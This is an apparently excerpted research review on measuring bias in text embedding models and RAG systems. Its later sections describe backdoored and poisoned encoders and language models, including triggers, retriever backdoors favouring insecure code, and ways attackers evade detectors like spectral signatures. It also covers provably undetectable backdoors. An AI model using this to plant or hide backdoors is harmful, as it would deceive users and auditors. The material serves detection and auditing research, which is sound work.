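Yashwant and colleagues checked whether different measures would agree on the same CVs, in an example with five jobs, 100 candidates and nine demographic changes. Similarity, presence in the top results and differences in error rates stayed within tolerance for every change. The average rank change and a score for ranking quality were borderline in some cases. One borderline result was for the neutral baseline, which contains no demographic change and so can't reflect bias from one. An auditor who skipped the baseline might have read similar results elsewhere as discrimination.

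### Do better models show more bias?

In *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, Uriot (2024) tested 19 models and found that those ranked higher on the MTEB leaderboard were more biased, with a correlation of 0.77 between leaderboard position and bias. Choosing a model is harder if accuracy and bias go together.

For gender, the study embedded sentences such as "This person's profession is nurse" and compared them with 20 female words and 20 male words. The score is the share of 48 occupations whose sentences were closer to the words for the stereotypical gender. It was 94% or more for most of the higher-ranked models. Uriot argues that a model has to represent gender well before it can connect gender with occupations, so weak models may score low because they miss the connection.

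Four models placed every occupation nearer to the female words, even when the sentence added that the person was a man. They still scored 38%, which seems to indicate little bias, because 18 of the 48 occupations were stereotypically female. The correlation of 0.77 is a rough estimate because only 13 of the 19 models had an MTEB ranking.

Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, found a similar uniform lean in Meta's Llama 2, which placed every occupation on their list nearer to "woman" and "girl" than to "man" and "boy". They found some agreement among the nine models they compared, which usually placed "nurse" on the female side and "manager" on the male side. But, as with WEAT, the choice of words could reverse a result. Cohere's model placed "lawyer" and "accountant" nearer to "girl" than to "boy", but nearer to "man" than to "woman". An audit should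 therefore use several word pairs and report the result for each.

Results from newer models don't clearly support the link between MTEB rank and bias. Across the ten models tested by Jouanneau and colleagues that have an MTEB score, the correlation between that score and the average rank shift in French is −0.56, so higher-scoring models tended to move profiles less. Without the three E5 models, the correlation weakens to −0.37, which is weak evidence from only seven models. The two studies also measured different things, since a model can be insensitive to the gender of a French adjective and still associate nursing with women.

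Jouanneau and colleagues warn that some results may be stable only because the model doesn't detect gender cues. The early Arctic models, for example, focus on English and may miss French gender endings. The second-version Arctic model is more convincing. It gave the best search results on long project descriptions and had little directional bias, so at least on this test, a company did not have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

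Uriot also tried to remove bias by adding a sentence saying that the person's gender was unknown. This often failed, and in several models it moved every occupation toward the female words. In a small search test, the altered query ranked texts about women first, while the ordinary query ranked gender-neutral texts first, then texts about men, then texts about women. Two searches, one for a woman and one for a man, together found all 15 relevant texts.

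### Skew that has nothing to do with groups

Retrievers also score some kinds of writing higher than others, regardless of topic. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured these biases with pairs of documents built from Wikipedia articles. The documents in each pair differed in one feature. For example, one gave the answer in its first sentence and the other in its last, or one contained only the answer sentence and the other also included the rest of the article.

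Across 250 queries per test, the retrievers tended to score documents higher if they were short, gave the answer early, repeated names or matched the query's spelling exactly. The effects of length, answer position and exact spelling were often more consistent than the effect of containing the answer at all.

The researchers then combined several features. One document repeated the name from the query and said something about it, but did not answer the question. The other contained the answer among eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers selected the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases, which shows that these features can outweigh whether a document answers the query. Few real pages surround an answer with so much unrelated text, so ordinary searches should fail less often.

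An audit that compares real documents could mistake such preferences for bias against a group. Suppose a site's biographies of women are longer and mention their professions later. A search for a profession would favour the men even if the encoder ignored gender. An attacker could also promote a hostile article about a firm by making it short and putting the firm's name first. Counterfactual pairs keep length and position nearly constant, so if a large difference between natural documents vanishes in the pairs, the writing probably caused it rather than the name.

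The swapped names can still differ in ways unrelated to the group, such as how common they are, as the CV experiment showed, and how many tokens they take up. If a sentence has nine other tokens and the model averages all the token vectors, a one-token name contributes 10% of the average and a four-token name contributes 31%. These percentages only approximate the name's influence, because the layers mix information between tokens before the averaging. Fayyaz and colleagues avoided one comparison between long names because shared tokens could have acted as repetition. An auditor should match names for frequency and token count, then check that the result holds for different sets of names.

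Any change of name moves an embedding to some extent. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) replaced the names of people and countries in film summaries with random alternatives. Across 14 models, the average similarity between versions of the same plot was between 0.68 and 0.89. In one example, a man named Alejandro feeds an injured bird. In 13 of the 14 models, this story was more similar to one in which Alejandro eats the bird than to one in which a man named Jelani feeds it.

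The effect persisted when all the replacement names came from one country, so swaps within a group are a useful control. If replacing one White name with another moves a CV by 20 places on average, a 20-place shift from replacing a White name with a Black one is not evidence of racial bias, but a consistent shift in one direction would be.

### When is a difference legitimate?

A difference between two versions is skew only if the change should not matter to the query. Dutta's queries don't mention race, so the racial descriptor should not affect the ranking. But if an officer searches for a White man in a red jacket, reports that describe a White suspect should rank higher, and an encoder that ignored the word "White" would return worse results.

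Manchanda and Shivaswamy count any drop in similarity after a change of names as bias. That makes sense for finding stories with similar plots, but they acknowledge that some searches concern particular people or places. Removing names before embedding, as they propose, would make such searches impossible. It would also leave in other details that can signal an applicant's group, such as the schools, addresses and choice of words that Wilson and Caliskan point out.

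Companies and topics need more care, because swapping the name can make a text false or absurd. A passage about storing waste from nuclear power makes no sense if "solar power" replaces "nuclear power". As with the attributes in an association test, the texts and queries should suit every target equally. For example, a customer's complaint about a late refund would work for most firms.

For real documents, the auditor needs to know which ones should rank high. Yashwant and colleagues use the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, which treats a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women are shortlisted. The ratio of their selection rates is 0.60, below the 0.80 threshold. But if 80 of the men and 48 of the women were qualified, and everyone shortlisted was qualified, then half of the qualified candidates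 in each group were shortlisted. The process then meets a standard called equal opportunity, and the gap in selection rates arises because a larger share of the male applicants were qualified.

That conclusion depends on who decides which candidates are qualified. Jouanneau and colleagues had a Google language model score 1.6 million pairs of profiles and searches. Three people checked 80 of the pairs, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This check can't detect a bias that the model and the people share, and the researchers acknowledge that the scores may not be neutral.

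## Does skew in the space carry through to final outputs?

A skewed ranking matters most if it changes the system's final output, such as a chatbot's answer or a classifier's label. Intrinsic measures, such as WEAT, use only the vectors, while extrinsic measures compare how an application treats different groups. Intrinsic measures are easier to run because they need only the encoder, but they are a poor substitute for testing the application if the two kinds of measure often disagree.

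### When a new model learns from the vectors

The best-known comparison, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), uses static word vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained the vectors with word2vec and fastText, a related method that also uses fragments of words. They made versions with more or less bias by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. For each version, they computed WEAT's effect size, trained a new model on top of the fixed vectors, and measured that model's bias.

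The two tasks were coreference resolution (working out whom a word such as "she" refers to) and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The extrinsic measures were the gaps between groups in precision (the share of the model's detections that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds).

The relationship between WEAT scores and bias in final outputs was not consistent across tasks, languages and algorithms. In coreference, WEAT scores correlated moderately and positively with bias for word2vec, but not for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the recall gap rose with WEAT scores when the researchers adjusted the finished vectors, but fell as WEAT scores rose when they changed the training text. The pooled Spanish results showed no positive correlation for bias against either women or migrants.

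Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of measure had been testing different biases. For example, one of the original WEATs measures how gender is associated with maths and arts, while the coreference test measures how it is associated with jobs. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors per condition and took the WEAT words from each task's data.

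| Task and words used for WEAT | Correlation with the task's gender bias |
|---|---|
| Coreference, standard WEAT words | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Coreference, words from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, words from the task | −0.14 to 0.33 |

The high correlations for coreference probably overstate how well WEAT would do in an ordinary audit. The researchers used expanded versions of the same word lists to change the vectors, so they moved the words the task depends on. Even then, vectors with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Matching the words hardly helped with hate speech, possibly because a tweet's meaning depends on more than its individual words.

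Studies of language models show the same dependence on the choice of test. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with extrinsic ones when both used the same dataset. The correlation almost vanished (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic measure used a different dataset. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models that sorted biographies by occupation. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in the results, and another well-known measure correlated less strongly, though five models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that an intrinsic score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

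### Does repairing the original model help?

If skew carried through reliably, removing it from a pretrained model should reduce bias in everything built on that model. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) with RoBERTa, a language model from the same generation as BERT. They fine-tuned it to identify occupations from about 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

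Before fine-tuning, the researchers altered the model by adding random noise to its word embeddings, subtracting an estimated bias direction, or replacing all its weights with random ones. These changes had little effect on bias in the finished classifiers. No matter how strongly the researchers applied the subtraction, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly from a biography that originally used "he" as from one that originally used "she". The pronouns had been removed from the biographies, so the classifier must have relied on other clues.

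The original model's bias correlated with the classifiers' bias, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxic comments. But in a regression, most of this correlation was explained by the fine-tuning data, which contained similar stereotypes. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. Reducing the original model's bias by as much as the repair did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

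Pretraining still mattered when the fine-tuning data contained little about a group. Steed and colleagues removed every comment containing certain identity terms from the toxicity data, but the pretrained model still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. A model with random starting weights lost its original pattern of bias after the same removal. A skew planted in an encoder could therefore survive fine-tuning on data that never mentions the target, although they did not test planted skew.

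*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that training a model to be less biased on one task before fine-tuning it on another could reduce bias in the second task. This training changes how the model handles a task, while the subtraction that Steed and colleagues tried only removes a direction from its embeddings.

### When a retriever uses the vectors directly

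Most RAG systems use an embedding model as it comes, without training another model on its vectors. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) found a much closer link between the embedding model and the final output in such systems. Each question in their test set had acceptable answers on either side. For 145 questions, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", the answer could be a man's or a woman's name. The other 200 offered a choice between a liberal and a conservative statement.

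They used one formula to score the retriever, the language model and the whole system:

b = (1/|S|) Σ [ b₁(s) − b₂(s) ]

S is the set of documents or answers. For gender, b₁ is 1 if an item concerns a woman, and b₂ is 1 if it concerns a man. For politics, b₁ marks conservative views and b₂ marks liberal ones. The score runs from −1 (all men or all liberal) to 1 (all women or all conservative). If 100 searches returned 35 documents about women, 60 about men and 5 about neither, the score would be −0.25.

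The researchers scored an embedding model by the top document it retrieved for each question, so its score also depends on the document store. They scored the language model on its answers without a retrieved document, and the system on its answers with one.

To vary the embedding model's bias, they fine-tuned GTE-base, which has 109 million parameters. Documents about women or expressing conservative views served as positives, and documents about men or expressing liberal views served as negatives. They made 120 versions, some by changing only the last layers and others by averaging the original and fine-tuned weights in different proportions. They then paired 20 versions per topic with each of six language models.

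For each language model, the system's bias rose roughly in a straight line with the embedding model's bias:

R = s · E + L + ε

R is the score of the whole system, E is the score of the embedding model, and L is the score of the language model. The sensitivity s is the slope of the line, and ε covers everything else, such as how relevant the documents are. The table shows each system's score with the original GTE-base and the embedding-model score that would bring the system's score to zero. The original GTE-base itself scored −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics.

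| Language model | Gender: alone | Gender: with retrieval | Gender: score needed | Politics: alone | Politics: with retrieval | Politics: score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | 0.34 | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | 0.35 | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
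| Gemma 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | 0.38 | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |

A neutral embedding model would leave almost all of these systems biased. To balance the answers, the embedding model usually has to be biased in the opposite direction from the language model. With the right amount of opposite bias, the small embedding model offset the gender bias of Llama 405B, which has about 3,700 times as many parameters.

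The language models followed the retrieved document more consistently on gender than on politics. A line through each system's original score and its zero point has a slope of about 0.8 to 1.1 for gender, but from 0.1 (Gemma 27B) to 1.0 (Llama 405B) for politics. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers train language models to avoid stereotypes about jobs and pronouns, but not to balance the public figures they name. In a further test, they could not bring the political score of Qwen 2 7B to zero, because the model had a strong political lean of its own and hardly responded to the documents.

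The political scores are also less certain. An OpenAI model labelled the documents. In a check on 100 of them, it agreed with human raters 60% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

### Why the combined bias is hard to predict

The straight line describes what happens when the embedding model changes and nothing else does. An auditor can't use it to measure the components separately and add up their biases. Llama 405B and GTE-base both lean liberal, so the formula without ε predicts a system at least as liberal as Llama 405B alone, which scored −0.81. The system actually scored −0.47. On gender, retrieval made Llama 405B's bias stronger and Llama 70B's weaker, although the two models started with similar biases.

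Kim and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality and relevance of the documents. The instructions may also have contributed. When a document was present, the political prompt included an instruction to answer "based on the CONTEXT", which may have reduced the influence of the language model's own political bias. The gender prompt only supplied the document.

Changing the document store had a more regular effect. The researchers built small balanced collections, with 352 documents for gender and 2,564 for politics, then varied the proportions. With Llama 405B, the system's bias changed linearly with the collection's bias, for both the original embedding model and the version that balanced the answers. That version remained the best choice after small changes to the collection. The linear relationship did not hold for an embedding model that the researchers had fine-tuned much further.

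These systems gave the language model one document and asked for a single name or choice, which probably maximises the retriever's influence. A score of zero can also hide opposite leanings on different subjects.

### Why both findings can hold

A classifier learns how much weight to give each part of an embedding. Suppose one coordinate reflects gender and another reflects medical content. A classifier trained to identify nurses may learn to give the gender coordinate no weight, so a skew there has no effect. But if most nurses in its training data are women, it may learn to rely on that coordinate. Cosine similarity has no weights to adjust, so the same skew directly affects a retriever's scores.

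Whether skew in the space changes the ranking depends on how close the other documents' scores are. Kim and colleagues measured bias after the ranking, so the linear relationship they found is between the retrieved document and the answer, not between the geometry of the space and the answer. They did not run association tests on their embedding models, and a WEAT score might have predicted the answers poorly.

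They also deliberately changed the embedding model, using the same type of question as in the test, and covered a wide range of bias. Small differences between ordinary models would be harder to trace to the answers. BiasRAG, another deliberate alteration, also changed the answers of several language models.

### The same control can add bias

Swapping the positives and negatives in this training would strengthen the bias instead of correcting it, possibly with little effect on search quality. On a set of standard search tests, the original embedding model scored 0.526, and the versions that balanced the answers scored 0.519 to 0.528 for gender and 0.481 to 0.526 for politics. An operator who checked only search quality would probably miss most of these changes, as with the model that Suri and colleagues trained to favour criticism of Amazon.

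An embedding model chosen to correct one language model's bias can also bias the system if the operator changes the language model. For balanced answers, Mistral 7B needs an embedding model with a political score of 0.53, while Llama 405B needs one with a score of 0.04. If the operator switched from Mistral to Llama, which has a slope of about 1, and kept the same embedding model, the system's score would be roughly 0.5 toward conservative views. Testing the embedding model alone could not show which system gave balanced answers, because both would use the same one.

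Two other ways of adjusting retrieval worked less well. Moving each query toward the word "female" or "republican" changed the bias but lowered search quality to between 0.369 and 0.506. Choosing at random among the top three or eight documents made no noticeable difference, because most of them were biased in the same direction as the first.

### Documents or retriever?

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) found in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* that the choice of documents usually affected a RAG system's answers more than the choice of retriever. They varied one component at a time and tested the system on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. Their document store held 66,695 sentences, including stereotypes such as "women don't know how to drive" and reversed versions such as "men don't know how to drive".

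Their score is positive when answers favour the advantaged group and negative when they favour the disadvantaged one. On gender questions that didn't give enough information to answer, GPT-3.5 scored 5.2 without retrieval, 14.5 when the document store held only stereotypes and 4.5 when it held only reversed stereotypes. The next table shows how much each language model's score moved on these questions when the researchers changed the documents or the retriever.

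| Language model | Range across three document sets | Range across three retrievers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 13.0 | 2.9 |

This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues. All three retrievers were ordinary, and 46% to 59% of the sentences they returned were stereotypes, whereas the document sets included some with only stereotypes and some with none. A retriever altered to return stereotypes more often could have a much larger effect.

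The share of stereotypes among the results was also a poor predictor of bias in the answers. The word-matching retriever BM25 returned the lowest share but led to the highest bias score in four of the five language models. An auditor who only counted stereotypes in the results could therefore pick a retriever that leads to more biased answers.

Zhang and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that stereotyped documents amplified every type of bias. For example, GPT-3.5's score for age fell from 41.8 without retrieval to 32.6 with stereotyped documents in the store. The documents were single sentences, many of them blunt stereotypes, so ordinary web pages might have weaker effects.

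### When the outputs and the embeddings disagree

Testing a chatbot's answers may reveal little about skew in a search system that uses the same model's embeddings. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked to guess, the models called florists male 82% to 88% of the time. Yet the models' activations for the florist pictures leaned female in the middle layers, and this lean faded toward the output.

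The gender skew inside Qwen2-VL influenced its answers. When researchers removed a gender direction from one middle layer, the share of nurses the model labeled female fell from 65% to 30%. Adding a female direction raised the share labeled female in other occupations, while a random direction of the same size changed almost nothing.

A small retrieval test compared the embeddings of the ambiguous pictures with those of clearly gendered reference pictures. Women made up roughly 70% to 80% of the nearest neighbours for florists and preschool teachers, but almost none of those for construction workers. An image search built on these embeddings might therefore link florists with women, even though the chatbot calls them men.

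Marin-Llobet and colleagues call this test preliminary. The embeddings bunch so tightly that distances between them may be unreliable even after correction. There were also few reference pictures, and they showed women in indoor service settings and men doing physical work outdoors. A picture of a florist may have matched the pictures of women because both showed the inside of a shop.

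## Can an auditor tell tampering from ordinary learned bias?

A high bias score shows that a system is skewed but not how the skew arose, since planted and learned skew can look the same in the vectors. Deliberate skew isn't always an attack, either. Kim and colleagues biased embedding models on purpose to offset the opposite bias in language models, and a test of the embedding model alone couldn't distinguish that from sabotage.

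A finding is evidence of tampering only if it is more likely in a tampered model than in an untampered one. An association between "nurse" and "woman" is hardly evidence, because encoders often learn it from ordinary text. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when a model ranks criticism first in searches about one retailer but ranks results about the retailer's competitors exactly as the model it was derived from did.

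### Comparing a model with its parent

An auditor can compare a model with a reference model to see whether a skew is new, but can't simply subtract one model's vectors from the other's, because the same coordinate can mean different things in each. Suppose a text lies at (0.6, 0.8) in one model, and a second model's space is the same but rotated by a quarter turn, so the text lies at (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0, yet both models would return the same search results.

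Relative representations avoid this problem. They describe each text x by its similarities to a fixed list of anchor texts, which each model embeds for itself:

r(x) = [ cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_m)) ]

If the first model places two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the text's profile is (0.6, 0.8). The quarter turn moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the profile is still (0.6, 0.8).

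A rotation alone wouldn't affect an association test, because it preserves every cosine within a model. But fine-tuning also stretches and squeezes the space. To allow for this, Jeliński and colleagues compare profiles over 1,000 short, neutral anchor sentences. For each sentence s about a group, they compute

b(s) = mean d(r(s), r(n)) − mean d(r(s), r(p))

Here d is the straight-line distance between two profiles, n runs over 100 negative sentences, and p runs over 100 positive ones. The group's score B is the average of b over 50 sentences, and ΔB is again the change in B from the parent.

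The researchers tested this on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each on harmless examples and another on harmful ones, then averaged the two copies' weights in five proportions to get intermediate versions. They did this with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Models with a lower ΔB tended to give more biased answers in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training method. The strongest correlation was −0.84, for Llama, and the weakest was −0.04, for Gemma with LoRA. On one benchmark, ΔB was lower for a Llama case with clearly increased bias than for a case without it 96% of the time. A test based on each model's raw cosines ordered such pairs correctly 78% of the time.

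Zero turned out to be a poor threshold. Jeliński and colleagues also fine-tuned 21 copies of Llama directly on mixtures of harmless and harmful data. The table shows some of the averages, alongside the change in a score that measures agreement with stereotypes.

| Harmful share of the data | ΔB | Change in stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.270 | 0.040 |
| 10% | −0.018 | 0.496 |
| 50% | −0.032 | 0.688 |
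| 70% | 0.002 | 0.659 |
| 100% | −0.112 | 0.682 |

Harmless training moved the groups further from their original position than harmful training did, though in the positive direction. The copies trained on 70% harmful data had almost the same average score as the parent, but agreed with stereotypes far more often. An auditor who read a ΔB of zero as "unchanged" would have passed them. Their scores stand out only when compared with those of the harmlessly trained copies, so a model with similar but harmless fine-tuning may be a better reference than the parent.

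The method has a more serious weakness for detecting an attack on one target. It detected that a model as a whole had become more biased, but didn't reliably identify which groups were affected. The researchers didn't test it on deliberate attacks, and they warn that a model trained to keep ΔB small isn't necessarily less biased.

For a language model, the method needs internal activations, which a provider may not share. But an embedding model outputs its vectors, so an auditor could compute the profiles without access to the model's internals. Nobody appears to have checked how well ΔB works on embedding models.

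### How much do two honest runs differ?

Two models trained on the same data still differ, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. A shift needs another explanation only if it is larger than this variation. When Jeliński and colleagues repeated their Llama training three times, ΔB had a standard deviation of 0.013 for the harmless data and 0.024 for the harmful data. The averages for the two datasets were 0.38 apart, so chance can't explain the difference.

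Gemma failed the same kind of check, because the pair of Gemma models trained on the same data differed more in ΔB than the pair trained on different data. With Llama, pairs trained on different data differed 7.9 times as much as pairs trained on the same data. An auditor therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured on one model holds for another.

The Llama figures also average out noise over 24 groups, so a single firm's score would probably vary more. Suppose that score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across untampered runs. A shift of −0.05 is then 2.5 standard deviations, and a shift at least that negative would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence if the auditor already had a reason to suspect that firm. But in a scan of 500 firms, about three would shift that far by chance.

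Testing those three firms with new sentences could confirm that this model places them closer to blame, but it couldn't show whether an attacker or randomness in training caused this. To find out, the auditor would have to fine-tune several copies of the parent model on clean data and see how far the same firms move.

### Searching an encoder for a trigger

A trigger is stronger evidence of tampering than a shift in an average, because ordinary training is unlikely to make a short, meaningless pattern override the rest of an input. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, the first method to look for triggers in an encoder, which was designed for images. Earlier scanners tested whether a small change to the input could force a classifier to output a particular class. They could miss a backdoored encoder if the classifier built on it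 didn't include the attacker's target class.

Such a backdoor gives every picture containing the trigger nearly the same embedding, and DECREE uses this to detect it. In one backdoored encoder, random pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE searches for the smallest patch that gives unrelated pictures almost identical embeddings, and flags the encoder if that patch is unusually small. It caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones.

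When Feng and colleagues trained a backdoor to avoid this clustering, the encoder escaped detection, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. The detection method may also miss triggers that spread across the whole picture. It doesn't handle text, because it searches for a trigger by making small changes to pixels, and words can't be changed in small steps.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, get around this by searching among token vectors, which can take any value. They noticed that a trigger draws most of the encoder's attention, which makes the vectors of all the tokens in the sentence alike. Their method, AMDET, inserts an artificial vector into ordinary sentences and adjusts it to meet three aims:

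- The sentence's token vectors should become similar to one another.
- The sentence's embedding should move away from its normal position.
- The embedding should differ from the one that a trusted anchor model gives for the same input.

The researchers tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 harmlessly fine-tuned versions of the text encoders from CLIP and two related models. It caught 89% of the backdoored versions. In a test on CLIP without the anchor model, it caught none.

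False alarms are a bigger problem than AMDET's overall results suggest. The reported figures imply that it flagged about 13% of the harmless versions of CLIP. Half the models in the test had backdoors, so most alarms were correct. If only one model in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 7% of the flagged models would have one.

Some of these alarms probably have a natural cause. In OpenAI's official CLIP model, Wang and colleagues found vectors that make the encoder ignore the rest of the sentence, although nobody had planted them. AMDET tries to filter out such cases by measuring how the search's loss changes around the vector it found. The loss surface is smooth and bowl-shaped around a planted backdoor and more irregular around a natural one.

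Of these methods, AMDET comes closest to what an auditor of a text search engine needs, but it covers only fixed triggers that send every text to one target. It would probably miss BiasRAG's trigger, which affects queries about a single group, and the Amazon preference, which has neither a separate trigger nor a single target.

### Trigger searches in language models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger searches on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model.

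The simplest search worked best. It adds each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. These results overstate what an auditor could achieve, because the researchers had included the trigger among the tokens to be tested and inserted each token where the trigger had appeared in training.

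Gradient-guided searches never recovered the trigger, but they found other strings that also made the models misbehave. In one model, 97% of random tokens produced the unwanted answer, so the trigger's first-place ranking there was meaningless. Finding a string that produces a behaviour therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted that behaviour. Hughes and colleagues report that a second test, based on the curvature of the model's internal response, removes most of these false leads.

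Longer triggers make the search harder. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that several methods that sometimes recovered a one-token trigger did much worse with a three-token one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme, says trigger reconstruction succeeded in more than half of the programme's test rounds. But the technique assumes a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers have the same effect. Many detectors also need examples of clean models to set their thresholds, as *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes, and an auditor may not have any.

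The token search could be adapted to an embedding model. An auditor would add each token to queries about a firm and measure how much further it moves them toward hostile documents than a typical token does. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 150 queries would require 4.5 million embeddings, which is feasible with a small encoder.

One of the *ToxScreen* attacks resembles the Amazon preference. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about a named public figure, with no other trigger. Depending on the model, 55% to 100% of answers about that person were negative, compared with at most 3% in other cases. A search for odd tokens would miss this, but an auditor who thought to ask about the person would notice it quickly.

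Inputs that only resemble the trained ones can also set off the response. Hughes and colleagues trained other models to respond to various names for one politician, and in one model, other politicians' names set off the response up to 97% of the time.

The researchers also trained some backdoored models to stay close to the original on ordinary inputs, which would make the backdoor harder to detect by comparing the two. This worked for negative sentiment in some of the smaller models. In other cases the backdoor failed to form, and in the largest model tested, the training badly damaged general performance.

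### Looking for poisoned documents

Some detectors look for unusual document embeddings instead of searching for a trigger. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried three detectors on a store of code. They had trained the retriever to favour insecure snippets when a query contained a common word.

Activation clustering groups the embeddings and treats an isolated group as suspicious. It caught 55% to 75% of the poisoned snippets, depending on the query word. The spectral signature method, which looks for outliers along the directions in which the embeddings vary most, caught none. A third detector, which looks for unusual tokens, caught 55% to 70%.

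The attack evaded the spectral method, but activation clustering found more than half of the poisoned snippets in every test, so these results only partly support Li and colleagues' claim that the attack evades detection. It's unclear how useful activation clustering would be in practice, because the study reports no false alarm rate for it. The token detector flagged exactly the same tokens in a store with no poisoned snippets, so it removed some poisoned snippets only because they happened to contain ordinary tokens that it mistook for suspicious ones.

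Detection also depends on the number of poisoned documents. Li and colleagues state that all the attacks they compared were effectively undetectable with only ten poisoned snippets. Ten can still be enough for an attack, and a group that small is hard to tell from a few honest documents about the same subject. CoordGuard has the same problem with passages that agree.

Detection can work better when the auditor already has triggered inputs. In ordinary text retrievers, Xu and colleagues found that the spectral method separated triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly, scoring 46.5 points from chance, where the maximum is 50. An attacker who tried to hide the backdoor could cut this score to 29.3 while the malicious retrieval continued.

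### What does a clean test result show?

The number of possible triggers grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, an auditor can test every one-token trigger, but there are 900 million two-token triggers. A test of a million different random pairs has about a 0.1% chance of including the right one. If the trigger works only for one of 50 groups, there are 45 billion combinations of trigger and group. A guided search can do better than random guessing, but only if part of the trigger produces part of the effect, so that the auditor can identify guesses that are close.

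Testing with real queries can put an upper limit on how often triggers occur in normal use. If an auditor tests n randomly chosen queries and finds no triggered result, the share of triggered queries is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After a million clean results, the share is probably below three in a million. This assumes the auditor would recognise a triggered result, which is difficult when the skew is subtle.

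The result limits only how often ordinary users are likely to activate the backdoor by accident, since an attacker can still put the trigger into a query on purpose.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can stay hidden from every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Its two main results are both about classifiers.

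The first construction assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, for any training procedure, an attacker can make a backdoored classifier that no efficient tester can distinguish from the original by querying it. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can create but anyone can verify. When part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the classifier's output.

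Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the two classifiers differ, even with access to the weights. But someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

The second result covers testers who have both the weights and the training data. It applies to networks built with random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. An attacker who controls only those random numbers can plant a backdoor, and no efficient tester can then distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. This holds if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

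Both results show that particular undetectable backdoors can be built, not that every real backdoor is undetectable. The attacks on embedding models described so far use other methods. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept, because most neural networks keep training after the random start. The second result also depends on making small changes to numerical inputs, which an attacker can't do directly to words. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that an attacker who relied on poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

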